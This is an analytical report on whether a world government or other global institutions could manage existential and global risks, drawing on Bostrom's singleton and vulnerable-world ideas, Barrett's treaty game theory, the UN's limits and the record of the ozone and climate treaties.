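# World government as a way to manage existential and global risks, and the obstacles to effective global institutions

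## What a world government is and what would make one adequate

A world government is a single political authority over all of humanity that can make, apply and enforce law. None has ever existed. About two hundred states divide the earth's land and people among them, and each claims final authority within its borders. Writers have proposed a common authority above the states since ancient times, mostly to prevent war. After 1945, many also argued that nuclear weapons, and later climate change, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence, endanger people in every country at once, while each government's power to act stops at its own border. Critics object that a world government is infeasible, undesirable or unnecessary, three grounds that Catherine Lu sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006). A critic can accept any one of these objections without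 accepting the others.

Global dangers also differ in how much would survive them. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) ranks risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He calls a risk existential if it threatens human extinction or the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Bostrom borrows a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only a war that kills everybody ends all later history. Most people see the vital difference as the one between peace and war. Estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for the total existential risk this century were fairly typical when Bostrom wrote, though they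 relied heavily on subjective judgment.

The definition of existential catastrophe includes both extinction and futures in which humanity survives but stagnates permanently. One of Bostrom's examples of stagnation is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change, so a world government might itself be an existential catastrophe rather than a way to prevent one.

### One ban under several arrangements

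The terms in this field are easiest to tell apart with an example. Suppose desktop DNA printers become good enough for a small group to make a dangerous virus, and people want to ban the unlicensed ones. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, the sociologist James Hughes (2008) suggested a similar policy of licensing those who handle the equipment and putting a location code on every machine so that inspectors could track it around the world.

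Scholars of international relations call the present condition of states anarchy, by which they mean that no authority above states can settle disputes or enforce rules, not that there is disorder. Under anarchy alone, each government would decide for itself whether to ban the machines, and a country with a strict ban would still be exposed to a virus from a neighboring country. Scholars disagree about how bad anarchy is. Realists liken it to the lawless "state of nature" described by the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in which each looks to its own survival. Hobbes himself took a milder view of anarchy among states. He thought that people suffer less from having many sovereigns than from having none, since states at least protect their subjects' work, and he expected leagues between states to be useful for as long as they lasted.

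Within anarchy, states have built a mix of treaties, agencies and informal rules called global governance. Under this system, the DNA ban would be a treaty. An agency would collect national reports, and customs officers would share information. A country could decline to sign, and one that signed and cheated would face complaints and perhaps sanctions from any governments that chose to impose them. The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter prefers this looser system, which she describes as "regulation without coercion", to institutions set above the states. The political scientist Thomas Weiss finds the present version "so obviously inadequate" that he wants some institutions with authority above the states.

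A world federation is a world government with power over global matters only. Its legislature would pass the ban as law, and the law would bind the laboratory's owner directly, even if the local government objected. Federal inspectors and courts would apply it. Member states would keep control of schools, policing and most taxes, which a unitary world government could also take over. Some writers use a stricter definition. For Richard Falk, a scholar of international law, a world government must include compulsory third-party settlement of all disputes, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature with the means to enforce its laws, and some central leadership. Falk thinks the world could have humane governance without any of these and would be better off that way.

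"Singleton" is a wider term than "world government". Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. On Bostrom's account, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code whose followers favoured one another until everybody else found it worth joining. In the DNA case, a singleton might need no statute or inspectors, because a sufficiently powerful machine could stop every unlicensed printer from working and otherwise leave people alone. All singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, but Bostrom says they may be good, bad or neutral. A federation whose members kept armies strong enough to defeat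 it would not be a singleton, even if it looked like a government, because it could not prevent threats to its own supremacy.

### From peace plans to existential risk

In the early fourteenth century Dante argued for a universal monarch, reasoning that two quarrelling rulers of equal rank need a judge above them. Once sovereign states had taken hold in Europe, proposals turned to agreements between states. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that Europe's princes set up a permanent congress, accept its rulings and make war together on any member that defied it. Rousseau thought this plan perfectly rational, but expected that only a revolution could bring it about, and that the revolution might do more harm than good. In the 1790s Immanuel Kant held that a world republic was the rational goal, but he settled for a federation of free states.

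World government came closest to being a mass political movement in the 1940s. In 1946 Albert Einstein called for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons, and the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. In 1947 five smaller groups formed the United World Federalists, which campaigned to turn the United Nations into a federation with power over armaments. Six American states asked for a constitutional convention in 1949 so that the United States could join a world federation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Soviet leaders saw every Western proposal as an attempt to impose American capitalism, and a universal federation became infeasible.

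The idea of world government returned in the 2000s in writing on catastrophic risk. Hughes told an audience of risk researchers in 2008 that they worried about the risks of government and forgot the "risks of anarchy". More recently, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi argued in *The controversial case for a world government* that world government is more plausible and more desirable than its reputation suggests.

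### What the United Nations can and cannot do

Bostrom describes the League of Nations and the United Nations as the two most ambitious attempts so far at a limited form of world government. The UN's founding treaty, the 1945 Charter, gives it limited powers. Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly, which may discuss almost anything and make recommendations. The Assembly sets the UN's budget and each member's share of the cost, but its resolutions on war, disarmament or a dangerous technology do not oblige anyone to act. The Charter also bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except where the Security Council takes enforcement measures.

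The Security Council has different powers. It has fifteen members, and under Article 25 all UN members agree to carry out its decisions. Once the Council determines that something threatens the peace, it may order states to cut trade, transport and communications with the offender, and it may authorise military force if those measures fall short. For the DNA printers, this could amount to a binding worldwide ban. However, a substantive decision needs nine votes and fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. A permanent member can abstain if it dislikes a resolution but is willing to let it pass. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*, Russia had blocked 162 resolutions by August 2026, including those blocked by the Soviet Union, and the United States had used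 its veto 95 times. Neither France nor the United Kingdom has cast a veto since 1989.

On 17 September 2026, the UN Security Council voted on the kind of monitoring power that a technology ban would need. The United States had proposed extending the mandate of the experts who monitored the UN's revived sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the draft, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Russia's delegation argued that the underlying resolution had expired in 2025 and that the Council had no legal basis for meeting on the matter. China's delegation blamed the United States for leaving the 2015 nuclear deal and for striking Iran during negotiations. A 2022 rule requires the General Assembly to meet within ten working days of any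 veto, and it debated this one on 1 October. The Assembly cannot override a veto, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

The United Nations also has no army. The Charter commits members to provide forces when the Council calls for them, but only under special agreements that each signatory must ratify at home. The organisation cannot tax anyone, so it bills its members, and some pay late or in part. The United States, whose share is 22 per cent of the regular budget and 27 per cent of the separate peacekeeping budget, paid $827 million in September 2026 but still owed more than $4 billion across the two, according to PTI's *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). That debt is larger than the organisation's entire regular budget for the year, $3.45 billion.

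José Navarro's *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026) reports that, because of the shortage, the Secretariat borrowed $250 million from a reserve fund in the autumn of 2025 to meet one month's payroll. Secretary-General António Guterres also asked peacekeeping missions to send home a quarter of their uniformed personnel. The Charter's penalty for arrears is mild. A member that falls two full years behind loses its vote in the General Assembly, but a permanent member would keep its Security Council seat and veto. When Guterres presented the next budget in October 2026, he could do little more than remind governments of their duty to pay in full and on time (Global Issues, *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says*, 2026).

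### Four tests of adequacy

An adequate world government would have to be strong enough to contain shared dangers and limited enough for others to correct it when it errs. The limits matter because a brutal world government might be worse than the dangers it was meant to control. The following four tests spell out these requirements. They are this report's own, and they apply to a treaty or an agency as well as to a full world government.

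1. Reach: its rules bind every state that matters for the danger in question.
2. Detection: it can find out when somebody breaks them.
3. Enforcement: it can make a violator stop, even a very powerful one.
4. Correction: limits on its power allow people to undo its errors and abuses.

Which states need to take part depends on the danger. A ban on a weapon that only a few rich countries could build might work if only those countries joined. A ban on DNA printers would need nearly every country, because a laboratory could move to any that stayed out. The United Nations includes nearly every country, with 193 member states, but five governments can exempt themselves and their allies from any binding decision.

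The difficulty of detection varies just as much. Hughes pointed out that satellites can fairly easily spot the plants that produce nuclear weapons, whereas a dangerous biology laboratory might fit into a fraction of a lecture room. Identically worded bans on the two could therefore require very different powers. Satellites may do much of the monitoring for a nuclear ban, while a biological ban needs inspectors with a right to enter ordinary buildings in every country. Governments also conceal information, as China tried to do with its outbreak of SARS. The World Health Organization then wanted every country to report outbreaks within 24 hours, but by Hughes's account it had no means of compelling them as of 2008.

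How well detection and enforcement must work depends heavily on whether a risk is global or existential. A police force that catches most burglars is doing well, but a ban on something that could end humanity has to hold every time, or enforcers must at least catch every breach before it gets far.

On enforcement, Hughes complained about UN plans that set sensible goals for disaster preparedness but relied on each country's word that it was meeting them. He wanted a standing UN army in place of borrowed peacekeepers, and an international police force to pursue people who break treaties on biological weapons. Such forces might well be enough against a terrorist group or a small state, but not against the United States, China or Russia, where the third test is hardest to pass.

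A world authority could be corrected through courts that can strike down its orders, elections that remove its leaders, a workable way of amending its constitution, or member states independent enough to refuse an unlawful command. It needs these safeguards more than a national government does, because when a single state goes badly wrong today, some of its people can leave, and its neighbours can overtake it or show its citizens a better way to live. Bostrom notes that these protections would not operate under a bad singleton.

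The more power a world authority has to enforce its rules, the harder it is to correct when it abuses that power. To stop the most heavily armed state from building a forbidden weapon, the authority needs more force than that state has. With that much force, it could also ignore a court, cancel an election or crush a member that objected. If the members keep the means to resist an abusive authority, they can also use them to resist a rightful one. Einstein's proposal is at one extreme, since sole control of offensive weapons would make the ban hold but leave nobody outside able to check whoever held them. The Security Council veto is nearer the other extreme, since it protects five governments from any misuse of the Council's powers but also prevents the Council from restraining them. The other 188 UN members have no such protection. Kant feared both kinds of failure. He expected the laws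 of a universal monarchy to weaken as its territory grew, and its "soulless despotism" to collapse into anarchy in the end.

Limiting a federation to a few powers eases this conflict only partly. Even an authority that only policed DNA printers would need enough force to prevail over the strongest state that wanted them, and it could use that force for other purposes. The political theorist Daniel Deudney, whose early work on nuclear weapons helped to inspire the argument that a world state is inevitable, now rejects any top-down world state as impractical. He favours a federal order in which states restrain one another and no single body stands over them. That would lower the risk of despotism considerably, but it is much less clear what would happen if the strongest member stopped restraining itself.

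## Why separate states do too little about shared dangers

A country can harm the rest of the world without being hostile to anyone. A country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions pays the full cost, but all countries benefit from the more stable climate. Economists call a stable climate a global public good because countries benefit from it whether or not they helped pay for it. Each government is therefore tempted to free ride, enjoying the benefit while leaving the cost to others. No power above the states can compel them to keep a treaty, so it has to be self-enforcing, which means that each party must prefer to keep it.

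In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) built two models of such treaties, and in both the treaties could do little to improve matters. The standard version, which is the starting point for *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett 2013), needs only a little algebra.

### Why a stable treaty has at most three members

Suppose that N identical countries face a shared danger. Each unit of protection, such as a tonne of emissions avoided, is worth b to every country, no matter who supplies it. A country that supplies q units pays (c/2)q², so each further unit costs more than the one before (the next one costs about cq). If Q is the total that all countries supply, a country's payoff is

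bQ − (c/2)q²

A country acting alone counts only its own benefit. It adds units until the cost of the next one, cq, equals the benefit the country gets from it, b. It therefore supplies b/c units, whatever other countries do.

The members of a coalition of k countries choose what is best for the group. Each unit a member supplies benefits the coalition by kb, so each member increases its supply q until cq = kb, which gives q = kb/c. If all N countries join, each supplies Nb/c, which is N times what it would supply alone, and the total is bN²/c.

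But any member is free to leave. One that does so cuts its own supply from kb/c to b/c. The k − 1 remaining members cut theirs as well, from kb/c to (k − 1)b/c, because a unit now benefits one member fewer. The leaver's cut comes to (k − 1)b/c, and so do the others' cuts taken together, so total protection falls by 2(k − 1)b/c. In multiples of b²/c, the leaver loses 2(k − 1) in benefits and saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs. It stays only if

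2(k − 1) ≥ (k² − 1)/2

Dividing both sides by k − 1 gives 2 ≥ (k + 1)/2, or k ≤ 3. In any larger coalition, each member would gain by leaving, because the saving from leaving grows with the square of the coalition's size while the loss grows only linearly. The limit doesn't depend on N, so it is three whether the world has ten countries or two hundred.

With ten countries and b = c = 1, the results are as follows.

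| | Total protection | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No treaty | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| Treaty of three | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| All ten cooperate | 100 | 50 | – |

Countries outside the three-member treaty gain more from it than its members do. Joining would reduce a fourth country's payoff from 15.5 to 14.

Suppose all ten states have somehow joined and one withdraws. Its costs fall from 50 to 0.5. The other nine supply 9 units each, so total protection is still 82, and the defector's payoff rises from 50 to 81.5. Only a penalty of at least 31.5 would keep it in. The nine could threaten to abandon the treaty, which would leave the defector with 9.5, but that would also cut their own payoffs from 41.5 to 9.5, so the defector has little reason to believe them.

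The problem gets worse as the number of countries grows. The necessary penalty is (N − 1)(N − 3)/2, again in multiples of b²/c. With 193 countries, that is about 98 per cent of what a country gains under full cooperation. A stable treaty among three countries would raise total protection from 193 to 199, while full cooperation would raise it to 37,249.

### What would change the result

The number three comes from particular assumptions about costs and benefits. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (2019) reports that the limit falls to two if the damage from each extra tonne of emissions rises as emissions accumulate. Larger treaties become stable if the cost of each further unit of protection rises more and more slowly. But then a country will join only if existing members multiply their efforts when it does, which leaves the early members doing almost nothing. In one of the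 paper's cases, 23 countries out of 100 form a stable treaty, and each supplies less than a trillionth of what it would under full cooperation. Different assumptions therefore change the limit, but it is harder to avoid the choice between a treaty with few members and one that requires little of them.

The assumption that countries are identical probably makes the model too pessimistic. Three large emitters would together achieve much more than three of 193 identical countries. The model also holds technology fixed. If an invention halved c in the ten-country example, countries acting alone would supply 20 units, more than the treaty of three achieved at the old cost.

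Governments also deal with one another repeatedly over decades. Under the folk theorems of game theory, patient players who expect to keep meeting can sustain any feasible outcome, including full cooperation, because they can punish a cheat later. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, objects that these results assume the parties cannot renegotiate, but governments often do. Punishing a cheat usually hurts the countries that punish, so once somebody has cheated, they would all be better off forgiving it and starting afresh. A government that expects forgiveness has little to fear from cheating. When renegotiation is possible, full cooperation may fail with as few as three players. Repeated dealings help most among a few neighbours who meet constantly, such as countries on the same sea.

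Cooperation is therefore often hardest where there is most to gain from it, because larger gains require stiffer penalties, which governments are less likely to carry out. Barrett is also unimpressed that states nearly always comply with the treaties they sign, since they may sign only those that require what they would have been willing to do anyway.

Trade sanctions can do better because countries value trade separately from the shared danger. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, bans members from trading those chemicals with non-members. Once enough countries had joined, the rest lost more by staying out than by joining. The threat was credible mainly because the ban also protected members, who feared that production would otherwise move to non-members. When Russia threatened to break its obligations, the other parties dissuaded it by hinting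 at trade restrictions.

Doing the same for the climate is much harder. Nearly all production emits greenhouse gases, so the sanctions might have to cover nearly all trade, and they would hurt the countries imposing them. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that restrictions strong enough to work may lack both credibility and legitimacy. Proposed climate clubs, whose members would put tariffs on outsiders, face this difficulty too. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) write in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that, even in theory, linking trade to a public good produces at best a coordination game, in which each country wants to do whatever the others are doing. Such a game can end with every country joining or with none.

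Fear of a catastrophe can also turn free riding into coordination, if everyone knows exactly where the catastrophe begins. Barrett's 2013 paper discusses an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which six players received €40 each and could pay into a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, each had a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. Only five of the ten groups reached the target, but the players were not allowed to talk. Barrett calculates that a treaty would have solved their problem. If all six agreed to pay €20 and one then withdrew, the best plan for the other five would be to pay €84 between them. The sixth player could pay the missing €36 or face a 90 per cent chance of losing everything, and either way could expect to keep about €4, compared with €20 under the treaty.

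This works only when crossing the threshold is bad enough. In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries must supply 600 units to avert a catastrophe. The effort is worthwhile for the group if the catastrophe would cost each country at least 50, but a treaty can secure it only if the cost to each is at least 420.5. The main difficulty is that nobody knows where the real thresholds are. One estimate put a critical level of atmospheric carbon dioxide somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million. With a range that wide, a country that contributes a little less makes disaster only slightly more likely, so countries again have an incentive to free ride. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be matters much less. For dangers that have never occurred, such as an engineered pandemic, it is hard to see how anyone could locate the threshold in advance.

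### Emissions, pathogens and asteroids

The treaty model fits dangers for which protection depends on everyone's total effort. Emissions are the clearest case, since a tonne avoided in one country is as good as a tonne avoided in another. A central authority can also add the most against these dangers. In the ten-country example, an authority able to fine each country 9 for every unit it fell short of 10 would get full cooperation, and if the fine worked, the authority would never have to collect it.

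Containing a dangerous pathogen depends on the country with the weakest precautions, since one lax country exposes all the others, as with the DNA printers. Countries are less tempted to free ride here, because a country that neglects its own precautions can bring the disease on itself. Countries with weak precautions often lack money or trained staff, which richer countries can supply out of self-interest without a world authority.

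Shared dangers are hard to manage when a country could act but refuses. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a pathogen so deadly that one malicious release could kill billions of people, and a state that declines to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects their privacy. That state might be admirable in every other way, but other countries would be safe only if a world authority or stronger neighbours could compel it to act. With ordinary diseases, one country's inaction is less dangerous, and vaccination can resemble the emissions problem. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies the treaty model to these diseases, with a coalition that does more when a country joins and less when one leaves.

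Deflecting an asteroid depends on the best single effort, because one successful mission protects everybody and a second adds nothing. If the mission costs less than a rich country would lose in the impact, that country has reason to pay for it alone. It may delay in the hope that another country will act first, but it does not need every other country to take part, or a world government.

It matters who controls an asteroid defence system, because a machine that can push an asteroid away from the earth might also push one towards it. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) cite the astronomer Carl Sagan's argument that such a system would raise the risk of extinction unless global institutions existed to foster trust. Joint control or open inspection might be enough to build that trust. Cooling the planet by altering the atmosphere would raise a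 similar problem, because one country might do it while others objected.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In a 2019 paper, Bostrom considers what would happen if people invented a technology much worse than any so far. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which Bostrom puts down to luck.

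Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, or solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, so the term includes disasters well short of extinction.

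He describes four ways in which a technology could do this:

- Mass destruction becomes easy. In Bostrom's example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and some of the few people who want to destroy a city do so.
- Powerful states gain a strong incentive to use a destructive capability. This would have happened in the Cold War if whichever side struck first could have destroyed all the other's weapons.
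- Very many people each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe, as with global warming several times worse than the real thing.
- A technology carries a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people go ahead with it by mistake.

In the first of these, safety depends on the weakest member, which may be a single person rather than a state. The third is the treaty problem Barrett describes, but with higher stakes.

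Bostrom considers four general responses and has little hope for two of them. Stopping all technological development would be nearly impossible and would mean permanent stagnation, though slowing particular dangerous lines of research can be sensible. Changing people's motives would not help enough. He guesses that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent, since one person with a sufficiently powerful weapon would be enough.

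That leaves extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. For the policing, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts human officers. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Global governance would be necessary to prevent wars and arms races, and to deal with states that refused to police their own people. A world authority that only settled disputes between governments would do nothing to stop someone making a bomb in a kitchen, and better policing within states might even make wars between them worse if they had no way to settle their disputes.

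Bostrom also argues against waiting until a black ball appears. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew they might be annihilated at any time, yet several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A dangerous biological discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, too little time to build a worldwide monitoring system.

This is a serious argument for some kind of global capacity, but it supports world government less strongly than it may first appear. One superpower dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency would also meet the need the hypothesis describes. Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The case for global control is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and nobody has a good way to estimate that probability. He also says almost nothing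 about the drawbacks of such control and does not decide whether the benefits outweigh them.

Bostrom calls the solution to a dangerous first-strike weapon "trivial" once effective global governance exists, because the authority can prohibit its use. That is true by definition, since governance is effective only if the most heavily armed states obey it, but getting them to obey is the hard part.

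### Would a world authority lower the risk of extinction?

Jebari and Adler use the term "world system of governance" for anything from a voluntary union of sovereign states to a single state with a monopoly on force, which makes it broader than a world government. They think some version is likely to emerge over the next few centuries and would lower extinction risk in three ways.

The first is war between great powers, the only kind of war likely to involve enough nuclear or biological weapons to threaten everyone. Jebari and Adler doubt that even a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, with their present arsenals, would lead to a nuclear winter severe enough to cause extinction.

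Second, rivalry between great powers creates danger even in peacetime. Governments that fear falling behind develop weapons quickly and neglect safety. The Soviet biological weapons programme could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax spores. Jebari and Adler expect similar pressure to make states careless with artificial intelligence.

The third channel is cooperation. A global authority could tax or sanction free riders and compensate countries that do their share. It could also build the trust that risky joint projects require, and free up some of the money governments spend on their armed forces, which came to $2.4 trillion in 2023. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries hoarded tests and protective equipment, withheld data and in some cases spread disinformation about foreign vaccines. In a deadlier pandemic, such failures could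 do far more harm.

Jebari and Adler define a world system of governance as a set of institutions that would significantly reduce the risk of war between states, settle disputes with accepted authority and greatly ease cooperation. The claim that such a system would lower the risk is therefore partly true by definition, and whether any real institution would have these effects is a separate question. They also treat a voluntary union and a world state as much the same for this purpose. Barrett's model suggests otherwise, at least for emissions. A union that had made war among its members unthinkable could still have many free riders unless it had the power to tax or penalise them.

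Jebari and Adler discuss a more basic doubt raised by the philosopher David Thorstad. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population. If the United States government cares about the survival of its own citizens, a world state that cared about everyone would have only about 20 times as much incentive to prevent extinction. Thorstad does not think this should reassure anyone who believes the risk is high. Jebari and Adler reply that how much each government cares would matter less, because a world authority would work mainly by changing the structure of relations between states, making war and arms races less likely and cooperation more likely.

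The reply is right about war and arms races. A government may care intensely about its citizens and still recklessly build a weapon because it fears that a rival will build one first. If every government cared 20 times as much, some might race harder. Removing the rival removes the reason to race, which Thorstad's comparison of incentives leaves out.

But for free riding, Thorstad's figure is about right. In Barrett's model, a country that receives a twentieth of the world's benefit supplies 20 times as much under full cooperation as it does alone. A twentyfold increase in effort against climate change or pandemics would be very large, but it already includes the gain from structural change, because the structural change is the end of free riding. The reply also barely applies to risks that do not come from rivalry, such as a lone fanatic with a virus.

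Rivalry might also survive inside a world government. A reader of *Singleton*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that conflicts between states would probably become conflicts between interest groups within one state, and added, "This is not a reduction to a solved problem." Such conflicts would at least be less destructive if the world state had really disarmed its members. In a loose union whose members kept their nuclear weapons, a struggle for control of the central government could be as dangerous as the earlier rivalry between states.

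Jebari and Adler admit that it is difficult to predict how much the risk would fall. They quote the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of human extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If that risk stayed the same every century, the chance of disaster within 1,000 years would be 84 per cent. On the generous assumption that 20 times the incentive would cut the risk to a twentieth, the chance would fall to about 8 per cent over 1,000 years, but would still be more than half over 10,000. Thorstad's objection is therefore strong against the hope of a safe future lasting millions of years, which was his target, but much weaker against building a world authority to protect people over the next few centuries.

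## What climate treaties have achieved without a central authority

Since 1987, governments have tried three kinds of treaty to protect the atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members and paid poorer members, the Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for rich countries, and the Paris Agreement lets every country choose its own target. None had an authority above the states to enforce it, and only the Montreal Protocol has come close to solving the problem it was meant to address.

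### Montreal: trade bans and payments

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required members to halve their use of CFCs, the main chemicals that destroy ozone, by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used little of them got ten extra years. In 1990 the members decided to end CFC use altogether. They also set up a fund through which rich countries pay poor countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. China and India joined only after that. Members could not sell CFCs to countries outside the treaty, or buy goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries. Eventually every UN member state joined.

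Members have since phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying substances. In a 2022 assessment for the UN, scientists expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. CFCs also trap heat, so the treaty has slowed global warming too. *The Importance of the Montreal Protocol in Protecting Climate* (Velders et al., 2007) calculated that by 2010 the treaty's cuts would do five to six times as much for the climate as Kyoto's first round of targets.

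The protocol even gives its members a limited power to legislate. A two-thirds majority that includes most of the rich members and most of the poor ones can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds those who voted against it. In practice, members have decided by consensus, but a reluctant government knows the others could outvote it.

Cheating did occur. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported, based on independent measurements, that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although governments were declaring almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China by measuring the air downwind, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

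However, ozone was an unusually easy problem. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites a US Environmental Protection Agency estimate that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancers, even if it acted alone. The United States therefore hardly needed a treaty to make cuts worthwhile. The trade ban and the fund mainly influenced countries that had less to gain, and the fund has cost rich countries only a few billion dollars over three decades.

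### Kyoto: binding targets and weak penalties

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for industrialised countries, which were to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. China, India and other developing countries had no targets. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and faced no penalty.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a member that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent, and lost the right to sell emission permits. But governments had yet to negotiate the next period's targets, so a country that was behind could ask for a looser target or refuse to accept any. Canada was far over its limit when it announced its withdrawal in 2011, and it faced no penalty. Japan and Russia stayed in but accepted no targets for the second period.

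Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 countries that took part in the whole of the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period met their obligations, nine of them by buying credits from elsewhere. But much of the group's overall cut in emissions came from the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc in the early 1990s, before the protocol existed.

Economists disagree about how much the Kyoto Protocol itself reduced emissions. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, 2012) estimates that it cut emissions within the committed countries by about 7 per cent. But those countries imported more carbon-intensive goods, and their carbon footprint, which includes imports, did not fall. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) found very little evidence of any effect on the largest emitters with targets. The effect on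 global emissions was small by either estimate.

### Paris: pledges and review

Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015. Each must submit an emissions plan every five years and report on its progress, but has no legal duty to meet its pledge. All members review their collective progress every five years, and a compliance committee can offer help and advice but cannot punish. A country that leaves loses only its seat at the meetings. The United States left for the second time in January 2026. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimated that its withdrawal would add 0.1°C to projected warming.

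In terms of the previous section's treaty model, the Paris Agreement includes nearly every country but requires very little of them. Its supporters hoped that regular reviews would embarrass governments into promising more each time, but so far this has hardly happened. About two thirds of countries have submitted new pledges in the latest round, and these pledges have made a negligible difference to projected warming, according to IIASA's *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026).

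### Emissions and warming at the end of 2026

The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion. These figures come from UNEP's latest summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). But emissions growth has slowed, from an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent since, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

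The only figures for 2026 are for carbon dioxide. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4 per cent, to 38.2 billion tonnes. They may instead rise, since Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5 per cent fall to a 0.6 per cent rise. The projected fall is partly due to the war in Iran, which disrupted oil supplies. Emissions from deforestation and peat fires are rising, so total carbon dioxide emissions will probably increase from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

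UNEP's projections of warming above pre-industrial levels this century have moved as follows.

| Year of estimate | Current policies | Pledges carried out in full |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

If countries also met their long-term promises to reach net-zero emissions, the 2026 figure would be 2.1°C. The projection based on pledges rose partly because participation in the Paris Agreement changed and partly because scientists revised their estimates of past emissions. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2°C between reports mean little. A separate UNEP report in September 2026 projected 2.6°C of warming under current policies, according to Argus Media.

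When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, warming was usually projected to reach 3 to 3.5°C, according to UNEP, so the outlook has since improved by 0.2 to 0.7°C. Comparing against older projections makes the improvement look larger. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on climate change, gave 3.7 to 4.8°C for scenarios with no new climate policy, but many of those scenarios assumed growth in coal use that never happened.

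Even the improved outlook leaves the world far from the Paris goal of limiting warming to "well below" 2°C and, if possible, 1.5°C. UNEP now regards a breach of 1.5°C as unavoidable. The best remaining path peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. The world would have to cut emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035 to follow it, but full delivery of the pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15 per cent.

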